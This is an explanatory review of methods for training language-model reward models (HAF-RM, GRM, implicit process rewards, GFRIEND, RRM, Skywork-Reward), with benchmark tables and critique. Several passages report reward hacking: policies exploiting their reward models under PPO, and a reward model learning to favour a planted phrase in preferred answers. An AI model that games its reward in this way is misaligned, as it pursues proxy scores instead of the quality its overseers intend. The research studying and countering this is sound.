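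Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO favours text in the style it has learned, and that its probabilities become unreliable when answers are unusually long or short, or worded differently. That could explain scores below chance if the better answers in RewardBench were in an unfamiliar style. HAF-RM trained on the same pairs with the same DPO loss but scored at least 79% in these cases, so the separate scoring layer evidently avoids most of this failure.

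### From better scores to better answers

To test best-of-N selection, Liu and colleagues had Phi-2 write four answers to each prompt and GPT-3.5 rank them. HAF-RM picked the top-ranked answer 33.8% of the time, compared with about 27% for the standard reward model and 25% for random choice. This is a real improvement over a standard model that barely beat chance, but HAF-RM still missed the top-ranked answer about two-thirds of the time.

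Much of that lead came from the models trained on Alpaca, where HAF-RM matched GPT-3.5 in 28.7% of cases and the standard model did so in 15.5%. On Helpful, the two were close, with 45.4% for HAF-RM and 43.6% for the standard model. The Harmless models did badly with either method, perhaps because they had learned only to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, and Phi-2 rarely wrote anything harmful.

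Mistral generated eight answers to each prompt, so a random choice would match the one GPT-3.5 ranked first 12.5% of the time. Averaged over the five datasets, HAF-RM chose that answer 13.3% of the time and the standard model 11.6%. Neither result is clearly different from guessing, although the same kind of model identified the better answer in a preference pair about three-quarters of the time. Eight answers from one model are probably much more alike than the two answers in a typical pair. GPT-3.5's ranking may also be fairly arbitrary when the answers are so similar, so even a perfect reward model might seldom match it.

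The PPO experiment used Mistral and the three chat datasets. Liu and colleagues trained one policy with each reward model and had GPT-3.5 compare the two policies' answers to about 500 prompts per dataset.

| Dataset | HAF-RM policy wins | Standard policy wins | HAF-RM win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 285 | 215 | 57.0% |
| Chatbot Arena | 346 | 154 | 69.2% |
| Helpful | 243 | 256 | 48.7% |

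HAF-RM's policy won clearly on Chatbot Arena, won modestly on Alpaca and tied on Helpful. The size of the win did not closely follow the gain in accuracy. With Mistral Instruct, HAF-RM was 6.8 points more accurate than the standard model on Alpaca but only 2.1 points more accurate on Chatbot Arena, where its policy won by much more.

With 500 prompts, the first two results are unlikely to be due to the choice of prompts, but a second pair of training runs could still produce different results. Liu and colleagues left Phi-2 out because its training was too unstable, and they say the benefit for RLHF needs much more study. They tested the version of each policy that earned the highest reward on validation data. Gao and colleagues' experiments showed that the version with the highest reward can be worse than an earlier one, so this rule may have picked policies that had begun to exploit their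 reward models.

### Faster learning and faster overfitting

Adding the DPO loss speeds up training. Liu and colleagues found that giving it a weight of just 0.1 noticeably changed the results, and that HAF-RM reached a given loss in a fraction of the time the standard method needed. HAF-RM also overfitted sooner, so they had to stop training early.

This speed may explain part of HAF-RM's advantage, because a method that learns quickly will be ahead after a fixed number of steps even if a slower one would eventually catch up. The listed settings are 3,200 steps with a batch size of 16. If each item in a batch is one pair, that is 51,200 pairs, or about one pass through Beaver Safe and nearly six through Alpaca. Liu and colleagues chose the best checkpoint on validation data, which protects HAF-RM from overfitting but doesn't help a standard model that is still improving when training ends.

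They raise a similar possibility. When they tested chat-trained Mistral models on the safety datasets, HAF-RM did worse than the standard method after training on Chatbot Arena or Helpful, but better after training on the smaller Alpaca set. They suggest that HAF-RM leads while training is incomplete because it learns faster, but that a fully trained standard model may carry over better to a different kind of preference. They say this hypothesis needs checking. A fair check would tune the learning rate for each method, train both until they stop improving, and repeat the runs with several seeds.

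The experiments are also small by current standards. Each input was at most 512 tokens long, and Chatbot Arena's prompts and answers already averaged 258 tokens, so the results provide little evidence about long answers. But one graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory was enough to train the reward models, so other researchers could repeat the work at little cost. No independent replication seems to have appeared since the paper was published in 2025. The closest support comes from Yang and colleagues' separate project, in which a reward model trained with the same two losses also beat the standard method.

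Liu and colleagues compared HAF-RM only with standard training and DPO on the same pairs. They did not test it against reward models with tools, reference texts or finer labels, so their results can't show whether it would be a good substitute for any of these. It would be easy to combine with them, though. For example, a developer could train with both losses on pairs that tools had helped to label.

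## Other ways to get more from the same preference pairs

HAF-RM trains a network to predict words while it learns to score answers. Several other methods also avoid new annotation. One uses a similar pair of losses but gives the word-prediction loss much less weight. Others turn a label on a whole answer into scores for its steps, train a judge model to write out its reasoning before deciding, or create new comparisons by swapping answers between prompts.

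### Protecting the network from its new scoring layer

A standard reward model starts with a well-trained network and a scoring layer whose weights are random. Yang and colleagues were concerned that training through this random layer distorts what the network already knows. Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) keeps the word-prediction layer and trains it alongside the scoring layer:

total loss = (1 − α) · Bradley-Terry loss + α · text loss, where text loss = −log σ(β log π(y_w|x)).

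Training on the text loss makes the preferred answer more probable and doesn't use the rejected one. Yang and colleagues set α to 0.01 and β to 0.1, so a preferred answer with a log-probability of −80 has a text loss of about 8. With the earlier Bradley-Terry loss of 0.371, the total is 0.99 × 0.371 + 0.01 × 8, or about 0.447.

When z is as low as −8, −log σ(z) is almost exactly −z, so the text loss is close to one-tenth of the ordinary language-modelling loss. Yang and colleagues also tried the ordinary loss with α set to 0.001, which has nearly the same effect on the weights, and got similar accuracy.

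Unlike the DPO loss that Liu and colleagues added in HAF-RM, GRM's default loss needs no reference model. Its weight, α, has to stay small, since Yang and colleagues found that 0.1 was already too high for the best results on unfamiliar answers.

The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on Gemma 2B, a model with 2 billion parameters. The held-out pairs come from Unified-Feedback, the training dataset. HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench contain other kinds of prompts and answers.

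| Training pairs | Method | Held-out pairs (%) | HHH-Alignment (%) | MT-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Scoring layer only, network frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Standard | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Standard | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM with DPO loss | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Standard | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
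| 400,000 | GRM with DPO loss | 73.8 | 79.2 | 73.4 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 pairs, training the whole network gave lower accuracy on HHH-Alignment than leaving it frozen, as we would expect if training damages the network. But the two methods tied on MT-Bench, so the evidence for damage comes from one test.

GRM trained on 40,000 pairs beat the standard model trained on 400,000 on both tests of unfamiliar answers, though it was slightly behind on held-out pairs. For unfamiliar answers, then, adding the extra loss helped more than using ten times as many pairs. This is the clearest case so far of a training change replacing data, although it replaced more data of the same kind, not richer data.

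The version with the DPO loss is the closest to HAF-RM. With 40,000 pairs, it gained only 1.3 points on HHH-Alignment, compared with 8.4 for the default loss. Most of HAF-RM's training sets had fewer than 40,000 pairs, so its DPO loss may have been a poor choice.

Yang and colleagues also applied the text loss to ordinary writing from web pages, books and research papers instead of to the preferred answers. With 400,000 examples this worked as well as GRM, but with 40,000 it worked less well. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from preserving the network's general language ability, and part from the preferred answers.

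With Mistral 7B as the base model, cutting the training data from 400,000 pairs to 40,000 lowered the standard model's RewardBench average from 76.3% to 68.2%. A version of GRM with a simpler scoring layer fell only from 79.5% to 78.3%. Most of the gap between the two at 40,000 pairs came from the reasoning category, where the standard model scored 57.9% and GRM 82.5%. Label smoothing, which just makes the training targets less certain, raised the standard model's reasoning score to 79.7%. The standard model evidently did unusually badly on reasoning, so the average overstates what GRM adds.

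GRM also slowed reward hacking. Using 20,000 training pairs, Yang and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. When the 7-billion-parameter reward models chose the best of up to 405 answers, the gold score reached 1.5 with GRM and 0.5 with the standard model. In PPO without a penalty for drift, the gold score soon fell with standard reward models but kept rising with GRM. GRM also held up well when Yang and colleagues reversed a random 25% of the labels. These errors were random, whereas polished writing can cause consistent ones.

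### Step scores from labels on whole answers

GRM still gives one score per answer. Labelling each step usually requires experts or a great deal of sampling, but Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, get step scores from labels on whole answers. They write the reward in the same form as DPO's implicit reward:

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

leaving out the prompt for brevity. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so this reward is a sum over tokens. If y≤t is the answer up to the end of step t, the running total and the reward for the step are

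q_t = β log(π(y≤t) / π_ref(y≤t)) and step reward = q_t − q_{t−1}.

Suppose a step contains the error 7 × 8 = 54. If its tokens have a total log-probability of −12 under the trained model and −8 under the reference model, and β is 0.05, the step reward is 0.05 × (−4) = −0.2.

So far this only divides one number into parts. Yuan and colleagues also prove that q_t forecasts the reward of the finished answer. Let z be any way of continuing after step t. Since exp(r(y)/β) equals π(y)/π_ref(y), its average over continuations written by the reference model is

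Σ_z π_ref(z|y≤t) · [π(y≤t) π(z|y≤t)] / [π_ref(y≤t) π_ref(z|y≤t)] = [π(y≤t) / π_ref(y≤t)] · Σ_z π(z|y≤t).

The last sum is 1 because the probabilities of all continuations add up to 1. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β gives

q_t = β log E[exp(r(y)/β)].

This kind of average gives more weight to continuations with higher rewards. If one continuation in eight has a reward of 0.1 and the others have −0.1, the plain average is −0.075 and the maximum is 0.1. With β at 0.05, q_t is about 0.002. Math-Shepherd's soft labels correspond to the plain average and its hard labels to the maximum, so q_t always lies between them. Yuan and colleagues argue that q_t is therefore more accurate, since hard labels overrate bad steps and soft labels underrate steps on hard problems.

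The proof holds for any two language models, however they were trained. It guarantees that the step scores agree with the model's score for the finished answer, but not that this score is right. If training has led the model to give high scores to fluent solutions with wrong results, its step scores will predict those high scores just as accurately.

### Comparisons with step-labelled models

Yuan and colleagues trained on eight solutions to each of about 33,000 mathematics problems. They labelled each solution by checking its final answer against the known one. These labels are more reliable than human preferences, but they are only available for problems with known answers. For the DPO version, they paired correct solutions with incorrect ones.

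They then had each reward model choose the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions from three policies on 500 MATH problems. The table shows the average of each model's nine results. Yuan and colleagues built their version of Math-Shepherd from the same problems and solutions, adding sampled labels for each step.

| Method of choosing | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One solution, no choice | 39.1 |
| Log-probability under the original model, no reward training | 45.8 |
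| Math-Shepherd, step labels | 47.8 |
| Implicit rewards, KTO loss | 45.7 |
| Implicit rewards, cross-entropy loss | 48.4 |
| Implicit rewards, DPO loss | 50.4 |

With the DPO loss, implicit rewards beat the step-labelled model by 2.6 points. Building Math-Shepherd also took about 39 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version, mostly to sample continuations. The cross-entropy version can learn from single solutions marked right or wrong, so it doesn't need pairs. The choice of loss matters, because the version with KTO, another loss that works without pairs, did no better than the original model's raw probabilities. Taking the most common answer beat both the KTO and cross-entropy versions when each was used alone.

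The original model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had no training on this data, yet choosing the solutions it assigned the highest probability was only 2 points worse than using Math-Shepherd.

Yuan and colleagues did not test an ordinary scoring layer trained on the same right and wrong solutions, so their results don't show whether dividing the reward into steps helps. The advantage could come simply from training on whole-answer labels. They did test several public outcome reward models, which averaged about 47%, but those were trained on different data. Best-of-N is also a weak test of step scores, as Zhang and colleagues found.

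Yuan and colleagues trained their best model further on Math-Shepherd's step labels, but it didn't help. The nine results averaged 50.4% before and 50.1% after. They warn against concluding that step labels are useless, since the sampled labels contain errors and their training method may not have been the best. Human labels might have given a different result. To clean up sampled labels, *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) proposes lowering the scores of wrong steps that a solution later corrects, then using the reward model's confidence to revise doubtful labels.

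One result seems to conflict with GRM's. Yuan and colleagues' best scorer, trained with DPO, could solve only 25.8% of the MATH problems, down from 45.2% before training. The KTO version improved slightly as a solver, to 46.6%, but was the worst scorer. A model can evidently get worse at writing good answers without getting worse at judging them, at least on problems like those in its training data. GRM's largest gains were on unfamiliar answers, which Yuan and colleagues mostly didn't test.

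Scoring with two models also takes longer. In best-of-N tests, the reference model increased the total time by 10% to 50%, with the smallest increase for the largest policy. Yuan and colleagues found that they could leave out the reference model with little or no loss of accuracy, perhaps because their starting model was already good at recognising sound steps.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FreePRM*, gave each step a provisional label based on whether the final answer was right, then used a correction to limit the harm from wrong labels. Their model scored 53.0 on ProcessBench, a more direct test of step scores. That is 24 points above a model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels and close to what Zhang and colleagues got with human labels, but comparing scores from separate projects is risky because other parts of the training may differ.

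*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists several more methods that avoid step labels, but not all of them are changes to training in the sense used here. SPARE, for example, relies on a reference to label intermediate steps, and that reference is evidence from outside the preference pairs.

### When whole-answer labels are enough

These experiments leave open whether step labels contain information that whole-answer labels cannot supply. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) partly answer this question in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* They treat an answer as H steps. At step h, the model is in state s_h, takes action a_h and earns a true reward r*(s_h, a_h). Step-labelled data record every reward, while outcome data record only their total, R.

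The learner has a set of possible reward functions and picks the one whose step rewards best add up to the recorded totals:

r̂ = the function r that minimises Σ [r(s_1, a_1) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R]², summed over the answers in the data.

Let J(π) be the true average total for policy π and Ĵ(π) the average according to r̂. If there are n answers and M possible reward functions, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy satisfies

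|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ c · H^(3/2) · √(C(π) · log(M/δ) / n),

where c is a constant. C(π) measures how well the data cover what the policy does. It is the largest ratio between how often π reaches some state and action and how often the policy that produced the data does.

Coverage of single steps is enough. Suppose the policy behind the data uses the right method half the time at each of ten steps, and the new policy always uses it. If a state records only which step the model has reached, C(π) is 2. A simpler analysis would compare how often the two policies produce whole solutions, which gives a ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

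The result rests on strong assumptions:

- The true reward function is among the candidates.
- The answers are independent samples from one policy.
- That policy sometimes takes every step the new policy might take.
- The recorded total is exactly the sum of the step rewards.

For language models, the natural state is all the text so far, so the last state and action identify the entire solution. In the example, C(π) is then also 1,024. Guarantees for step-labelled data depend on C(π) too, so the theorem still implies similar guarantees for both kinds of label, but both are weak when coverage is this poor.

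The factor H^(3/2) also matters in practice to a developer deciding whether to buy step labels. With ten steps it is about 32, and since the error shrinks with the square root of n, cancelling it takes 1,000 times as many answers. Jia and colleagues set such factors aside when they describe outcome labels as no harder to learn from "up to polynomial factors in horizon". The bound may be pessimistic, however.

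The theorem is also limited in mathematics because the label usually records only whether the final answer is right. A solution with two errors that cancel out is labelled correct. The theorem then applies to policies that reach right answers, but it doesn't guarantee that their reasoning is sound. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that step labels help mainly with detecting errors.

Jia and colleagues extend the theorem to preference pairs that follow the Bradley-Terry model, so it also covers the usual data for reward models. They conclude that any practical gap between the two kinds of label probably comes from the training algorithms. That's a reasonable guess when the data has good coverage, and it's a reason to look for better algorithms before paying for step labels.

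A step can be scored by the chance of success after it or by how much it changes that chance. If a blunder lowers the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.6, the first score is still a fairly high 0.6, while the second is −0.3. Jia and colleagues also prove that the change is always a sound reward for training, but that the chance itself can lead to a worse policy. Math-Shepherd's labels measure the chance, while the step rewards of Yuan and colleagues measure a change, which may be one of their advantages.

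### Judges that reason in writing

A language model can also use more computation on each pair by reasoning in writing before it chooses an answer. TIR-Judge does this with a code interpreter, but text-only judges such as RM-R1 can also learn to do it through reinforcement learning on ordinary preference labels.

RM-R1 improved when Hu, Shi and colleagues trained it on their own pairs, but that result doesn't show how an ordinary scorer would do after the same training, so it's unclear how much the written reasoning itself helps.

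The preference label is also a weak check on a judge's reasoning. A judge that picks between two answers at random matches the label half the time, so training often rewards reasoning that had nothing to do with the right choice. Guessing a numerical answer in mathematics rarely works, so a right answer there is better evidence of good reasoning.

Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GFRIEND*, try to get more from each label by using DPO instead of reinforcement learning. They built their judge on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

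1. The model learns from examples of written reasoning.
2. It judges each preference pair several times, with different prompts and random settings, and without seeing the label.
3. A program uses the label to separate right judgements from wrong ones. It then divides each group by how confidently the model wrote them.
4. The program pairs every right judgement with every wrong one, and DPO trains the model to prefer the right one.

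Two right judgements and three wrong ones make six training pairs from a single label. To measure confidence, Zhao and colleagues use perplexity, which is low when the model finds its own words predictable. A confident right judgement gets a level g of 2 and a less confident one gets 1. The levels for wrong judgements are −2 and −1. Each pair's DPO loss is then multiplied by

w = log(1 + exp(α · |g⁺ − g⁻|)),

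where g⁺ and g⁻ are the levels of the right and wrong judgements. With α at 1, a pair of confident judgements has a weight of about 4.0 and a pair of hesitant ones about 2.1.

This makes wrong labels more harmful. In the bridge example, the annotator without an almanac preferred the polished answer with the wrong year. A judgement that correctly picks "It opened in 1931" then counts as wrong, and training discourages that judgement more strongly if the model was confident about the date. More arguments about the same pair can't correct the label, because training uses the label to determine which arguments are good.

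Zhao and colleagues trained on 3,000 pairs from a public set of 80,000 and report accuracy comparable to that of models trained on large datasets. They selected those pairs for quality, which may explain some of the efficiency. The examples of reasoning in the first step may also add knowledge that the pairs lack.

The extra computation is considerable. Judging 3,000 pairs five times each means generating 15,000 judgements before DPO training can begin. As with TIR-Judge, extra computation is also needed after training, because the judge writes out its reasoning for every comparison.

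### Swapping answers between prompts

Written reasoning doesn't prevent a judge from learning that long answers usually win. If 80% of the preferred answers in a dataset are longer than the rejected ones, a model can be right 80% of the time by always choosing the longer answer. It can also ignore the prompt, because both answers in an ordinary pair are on topic.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, change the comparisons so that this shortcut fails more often. RRM stands for robust reward model, and it is a different system from the judges RRM-7B and RRM-32B. For each prompt, a program borrows the two answers from each of two other prompts, chosen at random. The six answers make 15 possible pairs, one of which is the original. The program labels the other 14 by rule:

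- In eight pairs, one answer belongs to the prompt and the other doesn't. The one that belongs wins.
- In six pairs, neither answer belongs, and the label is a tie.

Suppose the prompt asks when a bridge opened, and the program borrows a long, well-formatted answer about baking bread. The answer "It opened in 1931" wins, although it is shorter and plainer. If the program compares the bread answer with a brief one about tax, the result is a tie, so length and formatting alone no longer give an answer an advantage.

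Liu, Xiong and colleagues first trained an ordinary model on about 700,000 original pairs. Most of the new comparisons were too easy to be useful, so the researchers took a random half and kept those on which the first model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This left 2.4 million training examples, including the original pairs. Both reward models were built on Gemma-2-9b-it and compare two answers directly. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench.

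| Category | Ordinary training (%) | RRM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8 | 96.5 |
| Difficult chat | 51.5 | 65.6 |
| Safety | 78.5 | 83.9 |
| Reasoning | 94.6 | 90.6 |
| Average | 80.6 | 84.2 |

The average rose by 3.5 points, mostly because of the 14-point gain on difficult chat, but accuracy on reasoning fell by 4 points. Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest that style matters less in mathematics and programming, which would explain why accuracy on reasoning did not improve, but not why it fell.

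RRM had more than three times as many training examples, and so more training steps. A control with the same number of examples but no swapped answers would show how much the swapping itself contributed. The new examples were also the ones that were difficult for the first model, and selecting difficult examples can help by itself.

The effect on policies is clearer. Liu, Xiong and colleagues used each reward model to choose pairs for DPO. With RRM, the average answer shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters, and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. The uncorrected win rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%, so most of the benefit came from writing equally good answers in fewer words.

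They also compared RRM with ODIN, a method that separates length from quality inside the reward model. The policy trained with ODIN won 48.3% with the correction and scored slightly higher than RRM's on MT-Bench, 8.39 to 8.31 out of 10. Length was evidently the main problem, but RRM can also weaken cues that nobody thought to look for. When Liu, Xiong and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred training answers, the ordinary model learned to favour it, while RRM was much less affected.

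The ties turned out to matter little. Without them, the corrected win rate was 51.7% and the MT-Bench score rose to 8.44.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues claim too much when they offer a proof that training on the swapped pairs removes any influence of style on the label. The original pairs are still in the data, so a model could learn to prefer whichever answer belongs to the prompt, call a tie if neither does, and pick the longer one if both do. That rule fits every swapped label but keeps the old preference for length, so it would still pick the polished answer with the wrong year in the original bridge comparison. The experiments suggest that networks don't learn this rule in practice, but the method doesn't rule it out.

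The labelling rule can also be wrong, because it ranks even the losing answer to a prompt above an answer borrowed from another prompt. If the prompt is a dangerous request, the losing answer may be harmful instructions, and a borrowed "I can't help with that" would be a better reply. RRM's safety score rose anyway, so such cases were probably rare or did little damage, but a developer could easily exclude them.

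RRM is a borderline case because it more than triples the training data without collecting anything new. It builds the extra data from the existing answers, their labels and the record of which prompt each answer belongs to, so no annotator, tool or stronger model supplies a new judgement. By the test in the first section, this makes it a change to training, even though the training method stays the same. The developers add only the assumption that an answer to the question asked is better than an answer to a different question. A reward model can learn from that assumption without learning any new facts about bridges.

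## Data changes and training changes compared

Whether a training change can replace a data change depends on what is wrong with the reward model. A new loss function can help if the model failed to learn something present in its preference pairs, but it can't supply a fact that is in neither the pairs nor the underlying language model.

### The bridge example, method by method

In the bridge example, an annotator who couldn't look up the date preferred a polished answer that gave 1934 to a plain one that gave the right year, 1931. The most direct remedy is to let her look it up. She then prefers the plain answer, and an ordinary reward model can learn from her label. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) told annotators to search the internet when they were unsure whether an answer was correct. *Skywork-Reward-V2* required a search for every task that involved checking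 facts.

Thousands of correct labels can train a reward model to prefer answers with the right year, but a label about when one bridge opened doesn't provide the opening year of another. A tool or reference text at scoring time can supply the year for each new question.

Labels still matter when a reward model uses tools at scoring time. Suppose a search returns "1931", but the training label favours the answer with 1934. The model can lower the Bradley-Terry loss on that pair only by ignoring the search result, and enough such pairs will train it to ignore search results every time. Themis mostly avoided this problem because most of its training pairs contrasted a known right answer with a deliberately wrong one. RewardAgent avoids it by adding the fact-checker's verdict to a finished reward model's score, so the labels can't train the model to ignore the verdict.

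A span label helps only if the annotator knows the correct year. If she can check an almanac, she highlights "1934" as an error. Otherwise she leaves it unmarked, and a scorer like the one in Fine-Grained RLHF learns to treat the sentence as correct. A critic model or the writer of a rubric can also miss the error.

A better loss fits the wrong label more faithfully. HAF-RM's extra loss would make the polished answer more probable relative to the plain one, and so reinforce the mistake. Other pairs can outweigh it, however. Suppose the dataset has many pairs of this kind, the reward model can't tell which annotators looked up the date, and a share p of the labels favours the polished wrong answer. If Δ is the polished answer's score minus the plain one's, the average Bradley-Terry loss is

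−p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ),

which is smallest when Δ = log(p / (1 − p)). If 30% of the labels are wrong, Δ is about −0.85 and the right answer wins. If 70% are wrong, Δ is about 0.85 and the wrong answer wins, and collecting more pairs from the same annotators only makes that result more certain. Random errors therefore do limited damage, while errors that most annotators share become part of what the reward model learns.

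The language model's own knowledge can also outweigh some wrong labels, provided it learned the year in pretraining.

### What a training change can't supply

Two hypothetical worlds differ only in the year a bridge opened, 1931 in one and 1934 in the other. The annotator can't look up the date, so she gives the same label in both, and the language model's pretraining text doesn't mention the bridge. Any training procedure therefore starts from the same pairs and the same network in both worlds, and it produces the same reward model, which must be wrong about the bridge in one of them.

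Information theory has a general form of this argument, the data processing inequality. Let T be the true year, D the preference pairs, θ₀ the pretrained network and r the finished reward model. Then

I(T; r) ≤ I(T; D, θ₀),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. If the pairs and the network reveal nothing about the year, the right-hand side is 0, and no loss or architecture can raise the left-hand side above it. A search result raises the limit because it adds something new to the right-hand side.

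The results of Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, fit this argument. They used DPO to train Tülu 2, a chat model with 13 billion parameters, separately on each of 14 preference datasets. The best datasets raised its scores for truthfulness and following instructions by more than 8 points. But its score on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, was 55.4 before training and stayed between 54.7 and 55.7 afterwards. The experiment tested policies, not reward models, but it suggests that ordinary preference pairs teach few facts.

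### What ordinary training leaves unused

The inequality only sets an upper limit, and ordinary training can fall well short of it. For example, in *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) collected about 378,000 public preference pairs, selected about 80,000 of them, and trained the same models on each set. Training on the selection instead of the full set raised the RewardBench score from 92.6% to 93.8% for a model with 27 billion parameters, and from 91.8% to 92.5% for one with 8 billion.

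The full set contains every pair in the selection, so an ideal learner could have done at least as well with the full set as with the selection. The likely problem is that about 93% of the full set came from one family of synthetic datasets, which left the other data with too little influence. The selection did add some judgement from outside the data, since Liu, Zeng and colleagues decided to favour mathematics, code and answers from stronger models.

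Training changes can recover some of the information in the data that ordinary training misses. GRM, for example, did better on unfamiliar answers when trained on 40,000 pairs than a standard model did with 400,000. Yuan and colleagues got useful scores for individual steps from labels on whole answers.

### Different losses on the same answers

To compare losses fairly, researchers need to keep the prompts and answers the same. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate two answers to each prompt separately for helpfulness and other qualities, then say which answer was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They discarded pairs on which the annotators disagreed too much, leaving 6,766 for training. They trained every reward model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

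The ratings suit a regression loss, which penalises the squared difference between the predicted and actual rating. For the preferences, Wang and colleagues tried the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and two versions that use the strength m, which is 1, 2 or 3. With Δ now standing for the preferred answer's score minus the other's, they are

margin loss = −log σ(Δ − m) and scaled loss = −m log σ(Δ).

If an annotator rated one answer much better than another and the model scores it 1 point higher, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. The margin loss stays high even though the model already ranks the answers correctly, because it requires a gap of about 3 points.

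The scaled loss can sometimes correct a wrong majority. Suppose two annotators without an almanac call the polished but wrong answer slightly better, and a third, who has looked up the date, calls the right answer much better in a similar pair. With the ordinary loss, the votes are two to one, which favours the wrong answer by log 2, or about 0.69. With the scaled loss, they are weighted 2 to 3, which favours the right answer by about 0.41. But if the first two had also called their choice much better, scaling would not have changed the result.

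The table gives average RewardBench scores. In the last column, the model first learned from the helpfulness ratings and then from the preferences.

| Loss | Labels it uses | Preferences or ratings alone (%) | Ratings first, then preferences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | – |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | Winner | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | Winner and strength | 91.5 | 93.0 |
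| Scaled | Winner and strength | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Regression and the scaled loss scored almost the same. Wang and colleagues conclude that label format matters little if the loss uses everything the annotators recorded. The ordinary loss, which discards the strength of each preference, scored 1.2 points below the scaled loss.

The scaled loss and the ratings also worked better together than either did alone. Switching to the scaled loss gained 1.2 points without the ratings and 1.0 with them. To check that the second round of labels mattered, Wang and colleagues repeated the second stage with pairs derived from the ratings instead of the real preferences. This scored 92.9%, no better than the 93.0% after the first stage, while the real preferences scored 93.7%. Annotators had consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, so the preferences did contain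 information that the ratings lacked.

These differences are small. RewardBench has 2,985 items, so scores at this level have a sampling error of about half a point. Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench scores to pick the best of up to four checkpoints from each run, so some of the gains could be due to chance.

More detailed labels didn't always help. The annotators also wrote justifications for their preferences, and Wang and colleagues trained models to write a justification before choosing an answer. The best of these models scored 88.1%, while a model trained to output only the choice scored 90.0%. This is weak evidence against written reasons in general, because the dataset was small and the justifications followed no fixed format, but it shows that a developer can pay for more detailed labels and get a worse reward model.

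In a broader comparison, Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained the 27-billion-parameter model on the same 80,000 pairs with eight different losses. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss had the best average, 93.8%. Six others, including losses that require a fixed gap between the answers and losses that focus on difficult pairs, scored between 92.3% and 93.7%.

The remaining loss, cross-entropy, scored only 87.6%. It treats every preferred answer as good and every rejected one as bad:

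loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w)) − log(1 − σ(r(x, y_l))).

When cross-entropy is applied to each answer separately, a chosen answer scoring 2.2 and a rejected answer scoring 1.4 give a total loss of 1.73. Scores of 0.4 and −0.4 give 1.03, although the gap is 0.8 both times. The first loss is higher because the rejected answer has a high score. But a rejected answer may be quite good, since a preference label records only that the other one was better. Cross-entropy suits labels that mark each answer as right or wrong. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) used it with such labels, and the DPO and hinge losses only sometimes did better. The best loss therefore depends on what the labels mean, which is another reason to be careful about comparing losses and data separately.

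### Different data with the same loss

Changing the data made a larger difference than changing the loss function in experiments by Liu, Zeng and colleagues. When they trained the same 27-billion-parameter model on a public mixture of about 700,000 pairs, it scored 88.1%, 5.7 points lower than with their 80,000 pairs. Changing the loss function changed the score by at most 1.5 points, except with cross-entropy.

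This comparison overstates the benefit of the data, because the smaller set concentrated on subjects that RewardBench tests, such as mathematics, code and safety. The largest gain was on difficult chat, where accuracy rose from 71.7% to 91.4%. Wang and colleagues found that their own best model was within 2.2 points of the Skywork model on the parts of this category with human labels, but 10.8 to 19.2 points behind on the parts with GPT-4's labels. They suspect that the Skywork model had learned GPT-4's preferences, because some of its training data came from GPT-4.

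Some training prompts also overlapped with RewardBench. When Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed about 5,000 of the overlapping pairs and retrained the model, its score rose to 94.3%, so the overlap doesn't seem to explain the result.

The later project, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, kept the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and focused on improving the labels. Annotators first checked a small set of pairs, using search engines for facts and having a language model run any code. The researchers then trained a reward model and retrieved new pairs similar to those it had judged, up to eight for each mistake but only one for a correct prediction made with 90% confidence. Several language models labelled these new pairs, using the human-checked examples as a guide.

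After eight rounds, the researchers had about a million pairs. Reward models then helped select from tens of millions more without further human work, and the final training set had 26 million pairs. The finished reward models need no tools because the searches and code runs affected only the labels.

The table compares some of these models with earlier ones. RewardBench 2 is harder than RewardBench, partly because some of its answers are very similar. The last column averages seven benchmarks, including both of these.

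| Reward model | Parameters (billions) | RewardBench (%) | RewardBench 2 (%) | Seven benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 | 8 | 93.1 | 71.8 | 69.1 |
| Skywork-Reward, Gemma 2 | 27 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 71.2 |
| Nemotron, from HelpSteer2-Preference | 70 | 93.9 | 76.7 | 71.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 | 0.6 | 85.2 | 61.3 | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.2 | 3 | 93.0 | 74.7 | 77.1 |
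| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 | 8 | 93.7 | 78.2 | 79.3 |

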